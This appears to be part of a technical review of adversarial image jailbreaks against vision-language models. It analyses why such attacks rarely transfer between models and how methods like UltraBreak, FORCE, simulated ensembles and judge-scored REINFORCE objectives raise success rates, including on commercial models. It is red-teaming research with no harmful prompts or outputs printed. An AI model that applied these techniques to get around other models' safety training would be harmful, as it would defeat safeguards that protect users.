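The appendix points to a simpler explanation, because it shows that BLIP-2 repeated the user's question as its answer for both clean and adversarial photos. A model that only echoes the question gives the same answer whatever the photo contains, so its unchanged answers are not evidence of robustness. The proposed test would be uninformative for the same reason unless Liu and Lao first got BLIP-2 to answer questions about clean photos. Until then, there is little support for their suggestion that BLIP-2's connector could serve as a defence.

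Liu and Lao tested only one model outside the ensembles, GPT-4o, and uploaded a single image to it. The image was one of their two word-for-word successes, a screenshot of code that had made a small Qwen model produce the target web address. GPT-4o remarked on distortion, read the code correctly and did not mention the address. Liu and Lao kept no transcript and describe the result as suggestive. The screenshot carried noise from AnyAttack, so its failure is also weak evidence about how an image optimised directly on the summed loss would have done.

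## Explanations for why transfer fails

Researchers have offered two main explanations for why image jailbreaks rarely carry over from one VLM to another. One is that an image has so many adjustable values that a search can lower the loss on the attacked models in ways that don't work on any others. The other is that VLMs represent images differently, so an image fitted to one model's internal vectors has no particular effect on another's. The negative log-likelihood itself isn't the cause in either explanation, so if either is right, a different loss would help only by changing which images the search finds.

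### Too many ways to succeed

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that their images had too many degrees of freedom. Their argument depends on three premises:

1. An image has far more possible settings than a text suffix.
2. A few attacked models rule out only a small part of these settings, so many images satisfy all the models.
3. Most of those images rely on peculiarities of the attacked models, and the search has no reason to prefer the rest.

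The first premise follows from arithmetic. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are 160,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values with 256 levels each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁶′⁴³², or about 10 to the power 1.9 million, possible images.

Pixel count is a crude measure of a perturbation's freedom because many pixel settings have the same effect. When Fort tested how many images one perturbation could relabel, the number seemed to grow only logarithmically with resolution.

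A better measure is how much output an attacker can control. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) altered the internal vectors of a language model's first few input tokens and counted how many output tokens this could dictate exactly. Across models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, controlling one bit of output took roughly 16 to 25 bits of input. Replacing text tokens was about as efficient per bit, but each token carries few bits, so dictating one output token in a 70-million-parameter model required about eight input tokens.

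At that rate, a 20-token suffix could control two or three tokens of an answer. The image contains about 6.3 million bits and could control around 16,000 tokens if pixels were as effective as internal vectors, which Fort did not test. A suffix is too weak to force a long target word by word, so it has to exploit a general weakness that makes the model comply, and other models may well share that weakness. On that assumption about pixels, an image has enough capacity to force the words directly, which gives the third premise some support.

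The second premise rests on the earlier finding that the search fitted eight VLMs as easily as one. One of those searches had 3,328 target responses. By the estimate above, the image could dictate fewer than five tokens of each, so it was probably not forcing every response separately. Presumably one change in a model's behaviour makes most of its target responses likely at once, and each extra model uses very little of the image's capacity.

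The third premise is the weakest, because classifiers also take high-dimensional images. A 224 × 224 colour picture has about 10 to the power 362,000 possible settings. Even if each value can move by only ten levels in either direction, about 10 to the power 199,000 remain, far more than for any suffix. Yet perturbations of such pictures transfer between classifiers, including the universal ones that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on a single network. So a search over that many settings can still find perturbations that work on other models. Whether it does depends on how similarly the models respond to pixels, which the number of settings doesn't determine.

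Cui and colleagues provide evidence that how freely an image can be optimised still affects transfer between VLMs. They optimised an image without constraints on a surrogate, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model. The image raised the surrogate's attack success rate well above the rate with no jailbreak image, but it did not transfer to other models. They attribute this failure to overfitting in the absence of constraints. However, the constraints also favour smooth, recognisable patterns, so they change the kind of image the search finds as well as the number of images available.

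### One function, two internal arrangements

Gupta and colleagues propose that attacks on data can transfer between models, but attacks on a model's internal representations transfer only if the models' representations line up geometrically. For a VLM, they count text as data and treat an image as closer to an internal change.

They prove the distinction for two simple networks. The first converts an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers, then computes its output as a weighted sum with weights w:

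f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second stores the same information differently. Its internal vector is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀw. The two matrices cancel, so the outputs are equal for every input:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

Because this holds for every x, including altered inputs, any change to the pixels has exactly the same effect on both networks.

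Suppose an attacker instead adds a vector d to the internal representation. The first network's output changes by w · d, and the second's by w · (Qd). These changes are equal for every d only if Qᵀw = w, which an arbitrary Q usually does not satisfy.

For example, suppose the first network represents a picture as (2, 7) and outputs the first number. The second network stores the numbers in reverse order, as (7, 2), and outputs the second number, so both outputs are 2. If a change to the pixels turns the 2 into a 5, both networks output 5. But if an attacker adds (3, 0) directly to each network's internal vector, the first network's vector becomes (5, 7) and its output rises to 5, while the second network's vector becomes (10, 2) and its output stays at 2.

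Gupta and colleagues also consider a random Q that rotates or reflects the internal vector without changing its length. If d has a fixed length, the strongest attack on the first network points along w. The transfer ratio R is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and a random direction. It averages zero, and half the time it is negative, meaning the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Its typical size shrinks as the number of dimensions grows:

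average of |R| ≈ √(2 / πH),  P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often use vectors of 4,096 numbers. With H = 4,096, the average size of R is about 0.012, so the effect on the second network is typically a little over 1% of the effect on the first. The chance that |R| reaches 0.1 is at most 2e^(−20.5), or less than 3 in a billion.

An ensemble would barely help in this setting. If an internal change has its full effect on eight randomly rotated networks, its typical effect on a ninth is only about √8/64, or 4%.

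### Changing inputs and changing internals

The experiments compare attacks on data with attacks on internal vectors in several kinds of model.

| Models | What Gupta and colleagues changed | Effect on held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten image classifiers that differ only in random seed | Pixels | About as strong as on the attacked models, or slightly weaker |
| The same classifiers | The output of an internal layer | Little or none, with occasional transfer from the first layer |
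| Eight separately developed language models | 80 vectors placed before the prompt | Almost none |
| Thirteen versions of one Llama 3 model | 80 vectors placed before the prompt | Consistently strong |
| Sixteen Prismatic VLMs | A text suffix | Anything from no success to complete success |
| Prismatic VLMs | The vectors that leave the connector | Successful transfer |

The classifier test is the best controlled because the networks have the same design and training data. A single perturbation had to make 20 pictures of one class be classified as another chosen class, so transfer required the networks to give the same wrong answer. Pixel changes transferred to held-out networks even when the search had used only one network. Attacking up to seven networks did not noticeably improve transfer, and neither did allowing larger changes.

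A soft prompt is a set of vectors placed before a prompt. The language model processes them like word embeddings, but their values need not match any word. Gupta and colleagues optimised them to raise the probability of fixed target responses, the same kind of objective that GCG uses for text. GCG suffixes sometimes transfer, but these soft prompts hardly ever did, so the loss alone cannot explain the difference.

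However, the comparison does not settle which explanation is right. A soft prompt of eighty vectors, each with 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision, contains about 5.2 million bits, nearly as many as the image. It can therefore vary about as much as an image, and it is also an internal change. Either property could prevent transfer. The searches were also unstable, and some runs produced attacks that were weak even on the model they were made for.

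The thirteen Llama 3 versions help separate the two explanations. Gupta and colleagues made twelve of them by fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model on three datasets and saving copies during training. The soft prompts had as much freedom as before, but many now worked as well on the other versions as on the one attacked, so this much freedom does not prevent transfer when the models are similar enough.

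In the test of text suffixes, transfer tended to be stronger between VLMs with the same language model. Sharing a vision encoder made little difference, which is unsurprising because the VLMs received no image. Some successful suffixes had a higher loss on the target responses than unsuccessful ones, because the models gave harmful answers that were worded differently from the targets.

For the last test in the table, Gupta and colleagues skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors that the language model receives. These attacks transferred, and the researchers conclude that the connector stops ordinary image attacks from transferring. That fits the earlier finding that images made for a one-stage VLM failed on its two-stage counterpart, whose connector was initialised differently. But nobody showed that any image could produce the optimised vectors, let alone that one image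 could produce suitable vectors in several VLMs.

### Measuring how similar two models are

To check whether alignment accounts for the results, Gupta and colleagues gave pairs of models the same 100 inputs and compared their internal vectors in two ways. The first is the average cosine similarity between the vectors aᵢ and bᵢ that the two models produce for input i. The second is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each model relates the inputs to one another. If K holds the dot products between all pairs of vectors in one model and L does the same for the other,

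CKA = Tr(KL) / √(Tr(KK) · Tr(LL))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

| Pairs of language models | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 |
| Separately developed models | Below 0.05 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Only the cosine cleanly separates the pairs with transfer from those without. The proof suggests this is because CKA depends only on the dot products within each model. Rotation doesn't change these, so CKA can't detect the kind of mismatch that makes an internal attack fail. For example, if one model represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 1) and (1, 0), the cosine is 0 for both inputs but CKA is 1. The formula also omits the centring step that gives CKA its name, and this omission can push values towards 1 when all of a model's vectors share a common direction.

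Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors that VLMs produced for 100 small photographs. No pair of models had similar vectors just after the connector, though CKA was high for some groups. By the language model's last layer, VLMs built on the same language model represented the photographs very similarly. The models had apparently learned to process images in similar ways despite passing them to the language model differently.

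Studies of text jailbreaks complicate the theory by finding that internal similarity matters for text too. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They measured the similarity of two models by how often a harmless prompt had the same nearest neighbours among the other prompts in both. A jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other well when the two were highly similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar. Similarity therefore seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

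Angell and colleagues also trained models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests. This raised the similarity score of one pair from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks then transferred better in all three pairs they tried. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but imitation makes models more alike in both how they behave and how they represent prompts, and either change could explain the better transfer.

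Attacks sometimes transfer less well between models with more similar representations. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein et al., 2026) reports a rank correlation between CKA and the transfer of GCG suffixes of +0.91 for models from the same family but −0.34 for models from different families. It also reports that training a Mistral model to represent harmful prompts differently from another model reduced the success of transferred attacks from 36% to 1.1%. The training also steered the model towards refusing, so the change in geometry may not explain the whole reduction. Still, these results make it unlikely that geometry matters only for internal attacks.

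### Pixels are shared data too

Applying the two-network proof to images faces a serious objection. All VLMs take pixels as input, just as classifiers do, and an adversarial image is a change to those pixels. According to the proof, if two VLMs gave the same output for every image, a jailbreak for one would work perfectly on the other, however differently they represented the image. So when an image fails to transfer, the two VLMs must give different outputs for at least that image.

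*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) distinguishes representational similarity, which concerns the activity inside two networks, from functional similarity, which concerns what they do overall. The proof assumes that the networks are functionally identical and attacks their representations directly. An image jailbreak reaches those representations only through each model's own encoder and connector, so the proof covers it only if the image acts like a vector added inside the model.

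Gupta and colleagues justify this by arguing that, for the language model, text is the data and an image is a change in internal activations. The analogy is reasonable for the language model alone, but the attack targets the whole VLM. The explanation needs a reason why VLMs that respond similarly to ordinary images would respond differently to adversarial ones.

Transfer may fail because the models' connectors differ. Suppose two VLMs share an encoder that describes a picture with two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and that v₂ is almost zero in ordinary photographs. One connector passes v₁ + 3v₂ to the language model and the other passes v₁ − 2v₂. For a photograph with v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, both pass 1. For an adversarial image with v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1, the first passes 4 and the second passes −1. Training would not have removed this difference, because v₂ was almost always near zero in the training pictures.

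On this account, each explanation depends on the other. Freedom to change the image lets the search reach images unlike any photograph, and because the models' connectors differ, nothing makes the models agree on those images. Small changes to ordinary pictures stay closer to the images on which training has made classifiers agree, which may be why those changes transfer. This is a conjecture, since neither group of researchers measured how far VLMs agree on adversarial images.

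Connectors cannot fully explain why transfer fails, because image jailbreaks also failed to transfer between the Chameleon models, which have no separate connector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models also represent images too differently from one another for jailbreaks to transfer, but they did not measure this. They also note that others have reported transfer for less ambitious attacks, such as images made for a single request or images that only make a model's output more toxic. A universal image that overrides a model's safety training may have to depend more on that model's details.

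If attacks fail to transfer because models' internal representations differ, that protection may not last. Some researchers argue that these representations become more alike as models grow. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on the representations might then transfer more widely, though they did not test the effect of model size.

### An ensemble as a sample of models

An attacker who optimises an image on an ensemble of models hopes that it will work on new models, just as a researcher who trains a model on a sample of data hopes that it will work on new data. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this statistical analogy into a mathematical bound.

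They treat the ensemble's N models as draws from a population of possible models. Let L_ens(x) be the average loss of image x on the ensemble and L_pop(x) its expected loss over the population. The search finds the image x̂ with the lowest L_ens, whereas the best image for transfer, x*, has the lowest L_pop. The transferability error is how much worse x̂ does on the population. (The original version is for attacks that raise a classifier's loss on the correct label, so the signs here are reversed to suit a target response.)

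If the two losses never differ by more than g for any image, then

L_pop(x̂) ≤ L_ens(x̂) + g ≤ L_ens(x*) + g ≤ L_pop(x*) + 2g

so the error is at most 2g. The middle step holds because x̂ has the lowest loss on the ensemble. The main theorem then limits the size of the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ 4R + √[(18γβ² / N) · ln(2^(2 + 1/γ) · H^(1/α) / δ)]

Here β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). The two important quantities are R, which measures flexibility, and H, which measures dependence between the models. (This H is unrelated to the number of dimensions above.)

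We find R by labelling each model plus or minus at random, then searching for an image with a high loss on the plus models and a low loss on the minus models. R is the average success of this search over all labellings. If images can match any labelling and losses run from 0 to 1, R is about one half however many models there are. The first term is then 2, which makes the bound useless because the error cannot exceed 1. This is the freedom argument in statistical form, since results on the ensemble are informative only if the image can't satisfy every combination of models.

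H equals 1 if the models are independent and grows as they become more dependent, which loosens the bound. A standard statistical formula, separate from the theorem, gives a rough idea of the size of such effects. If the losses of any two models have a correlation of ρ, averaging over N models is as informative as averaging over N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation between any two models | Independent models that eight are worth |
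|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Eight near-copies therefore provide little more evidence about VLMs in general than one model does. Ensembles of eight "highly similar" VLMs did transfer well, but the held-out models were close relatives of the ensemble, and eight near-copies are a good sample of such relatives. An attacker's best choice of ensemble depends on which population the target comes from.

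The bound indicates which factors matter for transfer but cannot predict it. Even with independent models, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the second term falls below 1 only when the ensemble has more than 91 models. With eight models, it is at least 3.4. The theorem also requires a loss with a maximum, but the negative log-likelihood grows without limit as a probability approaches zero.

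Yao and colleagues' second argument for diversity uses a different formula and does not carry over to target responses. For squared error, the expected loss is the loss of the models' average prediction plus the variance of their predictions. Disagreement between the models therefore adds to the loss, which helps an attacker who wants a high loss but hinders one who wants a low loss, with every model giving the same target response. Diverse models can still be useful as a sample, but the image has to make them agree.

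The experiments used 54 small classifiers, with up to 18 in one attack, and attacks succeeded more often on a separate ResNet-18 as more classifiers were added. Gupta and colleagues saw no such improvement. Their classifiers differed only in random seed and attacks on one already transferred well, so adding more could do little to improve transfer. Neither experiment involved VLMs.

### What fine-tuned models inherit

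If an ensemble is a sample of models, an attacker who knows roughly how the target was made could generate a suitable ensemble. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, tested this on fine-tuned versions of public VLMs. A company might fine-tune a public model on its own data and keep the result private, so the attacker knows the original model but not what the company changed. Broadly, the attack looks for an image that keeps working under random changes to the public model's weights, which stand in for the unknown fine-tuning.

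The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2-VL on data meant to make them safer. Images optimised in the ordinary way on the public model never succeeded on versions with a retrained vision encoder. Images optimised on the simulated ensemble succeeded 96% of the time on the smaller model and 87% on the larger, even when every part of the model had been retrained. Without the random variation, the rate on the larger model was about 2%. The fine-tuned models had evidently kept weaknesses from the public one, although images optimised in the ordinary way did not reveal them.

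These rates count an answer as a success if it begins with the requested agreeable opening and contains no standard refusal, which is a weaker test than requiring the answer to be harmful and useful. The attack also adds wording to the prompt, but that wording alone succeeded only about 2% of the time on the fully retrained larger model. In a separate test without the added wording, a classifier rated 5% of that model's text as toxic without the image and 52% with it.

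Some of the ordinary images still worked when fine-tuning had changed only the language model, and retraining the connector as well made little further difference. A connector that has changed slightly from a shared starting point seems to block transfer much less than one with a different starting point, and the vision encoder mattered more in these tests.

Restricting how far the image could depart from a photograph had no consistent effect. When only the language model had been retrained, unrestricted images succeeded 52% of the time on the smaller model and 43% on the larger. The rates were 31% and 71% under the loosest restriction, and 30% and 41% under the tightest. Tighter limits should have helped more reliably if the image's freedom to vary were the main obstacle to transfer.

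Wang and colleagues report that their images transfer poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. Random variation around one model's weights covers models fine-tuned from it, but apparently not a successor with different pretraining.

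## Objectives that replace the exact target response

A different loss could still improve transfer if it led the search to images that other models respond to in the same way. Researchers have tried several losses that, like the negative log-likelihood of a target response, depend on the model's output.

| What the search rewards | Access needed | Tests on held-out models | Several models attacked together |
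|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a collection of texts, with no prompt | Gradients | Yes, on open models | No |
| Closeness in meaning to a target response | Gradients | Yes, on open and commercial models | No |
| A judge's score for the model's own answers | Gradients, sampled answers and a judge | None in the main experiments, which use text models | No |
| Target likelihood on one model, plus the predicted behaviour of others | Gradients of one model and labelled responses from the others | Yes, but the method uses those models' responses | Only through small classifiers |

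### A collection of texts with no prompt

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, searched for an image that makes a VLM likely to write any of 66 derogatory sentences when it receives no text at all. (Qi also led the 2024 work on how few tokens safety training affects.) The loss is

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x)

This objective is still a negative log-likelihood, but it omits the prompt q, and the target texts are not responses to anything. The attacker adds a harmful request only when using the finished image. Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a frozen model to a task by optimising its input. For a harmless example, one could optimise an image on 66 lines of pirate talk, then ask the model for a packing list, with the aim of getting the list in pirate talk.

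Removing the prompt also changes which output probabilities minimize the loss. When every target has its own prompt, a model can give each target a probability of 1. Without prompts, all 66 sentences are possible outputs for the same input, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The lowest possible average loss is then log 66, or about 4.19, per sentence, which the model reaches when it gives each sentence a probability of 1/66. An image that makes the model output one sentence every time has a very high loss on the other 65.

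On the VLM MiniGPT-4, the effect extended to topics that the collection of sentences did not cover. Qi and colleagues checked answers to 40 harmful instructions by hand. Their strongest image raised the success rate from 26% to 79% on requests for attacks on identity groups, which the collection covered, and from 49% to 91% on requests for disinformation, which it did not.

They then tested images made for each of three VLMs on the other two. The models continued short passages of text, and the table gives the percentage of continuations that an automated classifier rated as toxic in at least one way.

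| Image made for | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

Every image increased toxicity on the held-out models, by 9 to 23 percentage points. These increases are somewhat inflated because Qi and colleagues made four versions of each image and reported the most successful one for each pair of models. The two largest increases occurred when images were transferred between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which contain the same language model. It is also much easier to make a model continue a passage in a toxic way than to make it give a useful answer to a request it would normally refuse.

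Cui and colleagues later applied that harder standard. They optimised an image by the same method on Qwen2-VL and had a judge model decide whether answers fulfilled harmful requests. The image barely changed the average success rate on five held-out models, which went from 40.6% without an attack to 41.5% on SafeBench and from 6.0% to 5.6% on AdvBench. On Qwen2-VL itself, the SafeBench rate fell from 18.4% to 1.0%. The image may have made the model write text like the derogatory sentences instead of answering, which would count as toxic but not as fulfilling the request.

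### Rewarding the right meaning

Cui and colleagues' own attack, UltraBreak, keeps the prompt and the target response but accepts other wordings. At each position t in the target, the model predicts a probability pₜ(v) for every token v. UltraBreak uses these probabilities to average the tokens' embeddings e(v), then compares the average with a vector gₜ that stands for the meaning of the target from that position onwards:

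L(x) = (1/T) Σₜ [1 − cos(μₜ, gₜ)],  where μₜ = Σᵥ pₜ(v) e(v)

Suppose "Happy" has the embedding (1, 0), "Glad" (0.8, 0.6) and "Sorry" (0, 1), and that gₜ is the embedding of "Happy". The two losses then disagree about which of these images is better:

| | Image A: "Happy" 0.3, "Sorry" 0.7 | Image B: "Happy" 0.1, "Glad" 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| Semantic loss | 0.61 | 0.16 |

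The negative log-likelihood favours the image that usually gets a refusal, and the semantic loss favours the one that gets an agreeable paraphrase.

The semantic loss still relies on teacher forcing, and it can accept unsuitable tokens. Cui and colleagues varied how widely the vector gₜ blends the current target token with later ones. With no blending, the model gave the exact first word a probability of 100%. With moderate blending, some probability moved to useful alternatives, such as the numeral that begins a list. With too much blending, the most likely first token was a comma, which occurs later in the target but is useless as an opening.

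The loss also gives a weaker signal at the start of a search. The average embedding changes with the logit zᵥ of token v according to

∂μₜ/∂zᵥ = pₜ(v) (e(v) − μₜ)

which is close to zero for any token with almost no probability. The negative log-likelihood has its strongest gradient in exactly that situation. Cui and colleagues add an instruction to the prompt that asks for an agreeable opening, which probably makes up for this by giving the opening some probability from the beginning. The instruction remains in the prompt during testing, so the image is only part of the attack.

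### What the UltraBreak ablation can separate

UltraBreak also constrains the image. The search moves, rotates and rescales it at random, limits extreme pixel values and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Cui and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the success rates on SafeBench, with a further average that leaves out LLaVA:

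| Version | Surrogate (Qwen2-VL) | Average of four held-out models | Average without LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no adversarial image | 15.9% | 40.8% | 23.7% |
| Semantic loss, no image constraints | 89.8% | 52.0% | 41.4% |
| Cross-entropy, with constraints | 72.4% | 55.8% | 45.8% |
| Semantic loss, with constraints | 81.6% | 71.8% | 66.4% |

Switching from cross-entropy to the semantic loss added 16 points to the four-model average when the constraints were already in place. Adding the constraints to the semantic loss raised the average by 20 points, so both changes contributed to the result.

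The table lacks the fourth combination, cross-entropy without constraints, which is the closest to Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. Cui and colleagues ran this combination to compare computing times but reported no success rate, so readers cannot tell whether the semantic loss helps an unconstrained image to transfer.

Another version of the attack casts doubt on whether the gain came from accepting paraphrases. In the full method, the weights that blend the target's tokens into gₜ adapt to the model's current predictions. When Cui and colleagues removed this adaptive weighting but kept the rest of the semantic loss and the constraints, the average was 57.5%, barely above the 55.8% for cross-entropy. Most of the gain from the new loss therefore depended on the weighting. The AdvBench results for this version can't confirm or refute this, because two of the held-out rates look like a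 copying error. They are identical to the SafeBench rates and don't correspond to any whole number of AdvBench's 520 requests.

The choice of baseline also affects how the results should be read. LLaVA complied with 92.1% of the SafeBench requests when given the altered prompt without an adversarial image, and with 88.3% under the full attack, so including it raises every average without showing any transfer. GLM-4.1V complied with 46.0% of the plain requests but only 7.6% of those with the added instruction. The unconstrained image raised compliance to 47.6%, a large gain over the altered prompt but almost none over the plain request.

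AdvBench provides better evidence that the full attack transfers, because the models rarely comply with its requests without the attack. Average success on five held-out models rose from 6.0% to 52.2%. The gain in answer quality varied between models. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing harmful answers are, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat but only from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V.

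On three small commercial models, the average success rate was 32.3% with the attack and 20.0% without it. Each model gained between 10 and 14 points. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so each gain is only five to seven more successes, and some of these may be due to the altered prompt rather than the image. The attack did little or nothing to raise the success rate on larger models. The rate rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

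Cui and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between those models and their 7-billion-parameter surrogate. In tests within the Qwen family, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate or a smaller target. They used only one surrogate at a time, which makes the transfer to open models more impressive but leaves the semantic loss untested in an ensemble. In principle, researchers could sum it over models as easily as the negative log-likelihood. Each model's loss lies between 0 and 2, so no single model could dominate the total with an extremely high loss.

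### Sharp and flat loss surfaces

Cui and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of earlier attacks to the shape of the loss. If a held-out model's loss resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, an image in a narrow dip on the surrogate may lie outside the corresponding dip on the other model. An image in a wide, flat basin would still be inside the basin after the shift. *LGV* (2022) calls this the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis, and Chen and colleagues use similar reasoning to justify their search for flat regions.

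Cui and colleagues plotted both losses around partly optimised images to test the idea. The cross-entropy surface had sharp fluctuations and scattered minima, while the semantic loss was smoother. They call this smoothing "crucial" for universal and transferable jailbreaks, but the plots are weak evidence for that.

One loss surface can look smoother than another just because the two losses have different scales. For a single target with probability p, the losses −log p and 1 − p rank all images identically, so they have the same best image. But when p rises from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, −log p falls by 11.5, while 1 − p falls by only 0.0001. A plot of 1 − p therefore looks almost flat where a plot of −log p is steep.

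The ablation also fits the explanation poorly. Cui and colleagues say the image constraints make the loss surface more irregular, yet adding them improved transfer. A rough surface may mainly make it harder to find a good image, which would explain why cross-entropy with constraints had a lower success rate than the full method even on the surrogate.

*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument more directly by flattening the loss surface while keeping the exact target response. It first measured how fragile ordinary adversarial images are on LLaVA-1.5. The loss at the finished image was close to zero, but a pixel change of 0.03 in an unfavourable direction raised it above 0.28, enough to make the attack fail. Changing the model's weights by 0.0002 could have the same effect.

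The method favours images that keep working when the model's early layers represent them slightly differently, and it reduces the influence of fine visual detail. The table compares it with the standard attack on 100 harmful requests. In the last two columns, a request counts as a success if any of 100 images works.

| Held-out model | One image, standard | One image, FORCE | Any of 100, standard | Any of 100, FORCE |
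|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 26% | 26% | 61% | 69% |
| InstructBLIP | 53% | 55% | 84% | 92% |
| Idefics3 | 36% | 42% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1% | 4% | 5% | 11% |

An attack can thus keep an exact target and transfer somewhat better, but the effect is small. With one image, the gain is 0 to 6 requests out of 100, which could be chance. The other test is very lenient, because if each image had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one would work on 63% of requests. The comparison also omits the success rate of an unaltered image, so it is unclear how much of either attack's success is due to transfer.

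Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% on commercial models, but the success counts are very small. On the same 100 requests, with 100 images allowed per request, successes rose from one to two on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and stayed at ten on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Studies of image classifiers give the hypothesis more support. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) reports a very strong correlation between flatness and transfer. However, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) acknowledges that the link lacks a theoretical analysis, and *LGV* points out that not every kind of flatness can help. For example, a search can't make progress on a surface with no gradient, even though that surface is perfectly flat.

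Low-loss images for an exact target may belong to one connected region even when they look separate in a plot along a few directions. Zhang and colleagues found two images with a low negative log-likelihood on Qwen3-VL. Along the straight line between them, the loss rose to 5.26, and the attack worked at only 12 of 21 points. They then found a curve between the same two images along which the loss never exceeded 0.0001 and the attack worked at all 21 points.

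### Scoring the model's own answers

The losses so far all start from texts that the researchers chose in advance. Geisler and colleagues instead let the model write its own answers and reward those that a judge model rates as harmful. If R(y) is the judge's score for answer y, from 0 to 1, they look for the input x that maximises the expected score:

J(x) = Σ p(y | x) R(y), over all possible answers y

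If R(y) is the true probability that an answer is harmful, J(x) is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. This is the probability an attacker cares about, so any increase in it is by definition a stronger attack.

Because gradients do not pass through the choice of tokens, Geisler and colleagues use REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning based on the identity

∇J(x) = Σ p(y | x) R(y) ∇log p(y | x)

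They estimate this sum from a few answers at each step. Each answer contributes the gradient of its own log-likelihood, weighted by how far its score is above or below the average of the others. The calculation therefore still uses log-likelihoods, but of texts that change as the model's answers change. The usual attack is the special case in which the only answer used at every step is the fixed target, with a score of 1.

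Suppose a model trained to refuse recipes can give only three answers, each treated as a single choice with its own logit. The fixed target is the first answer. The last two columns show how strongly each objective raises or lowers each answer's logit.

| Answer | Probability | Judge's score | Fixed target | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup", and nothing more | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.05 |
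| "Soften an onion, add lentils and stock, and simmer." | 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | +0.09 |
| "Sorry, I can't help with recipes." | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.04 |

The fixed target makes the useful answer less likely, because the useful answer competes with the empty one. Maximizing the expected score makes only the useful answer more likely, but it provides a much weaker signal, which disappears as that answer's probability approaches zero. If a model gives a useful answer once in a thousand attempts, the search will rarely have one to reward.

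Geisler and colleagues therefore include the ordinary fixed target among the samples to start the search. On Llama 3, the success rate was 35% with the fixed target alone and hardly changed when they added a random answer. It reached 56% when they also kept the most likely harmful answer found so far, and 73% when they added the model's most probable current answer.

In one run on Llama 3, the usual loss on the fixed target fell at first, then rose once the model's most probable answer had become harmful, even though the attack was still improving.

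Geisler and colleagues found that the new objective raised success on all five text models with both GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD treats the choice of tokens as continuous values and follows the gradient.

| Model attacked | GCG, fixed target | GCG, expected score | PGD, fixed target | PGD, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 (2 billion parameters) | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
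| Gemma 1.1 (7 billion) | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 (7 billion) | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The PGD results are a better guide to images than the GCG results because PGD also works on continuous values, as pixels are. With GCG, much of the improvement came from using the new objective to choose among many candidate suffixes at each step, and an ordinary image search has no such step. Random substitutions chosen with the new objective also beat standard GCG by a wide margin. The GCG tests used the same judge for the search and the final scores, which could favor suffixes that suit only that judge. The PGD tests used a different judge for the final scores. On the two Llama models, the gains with PGD were much smaller than with GCG.

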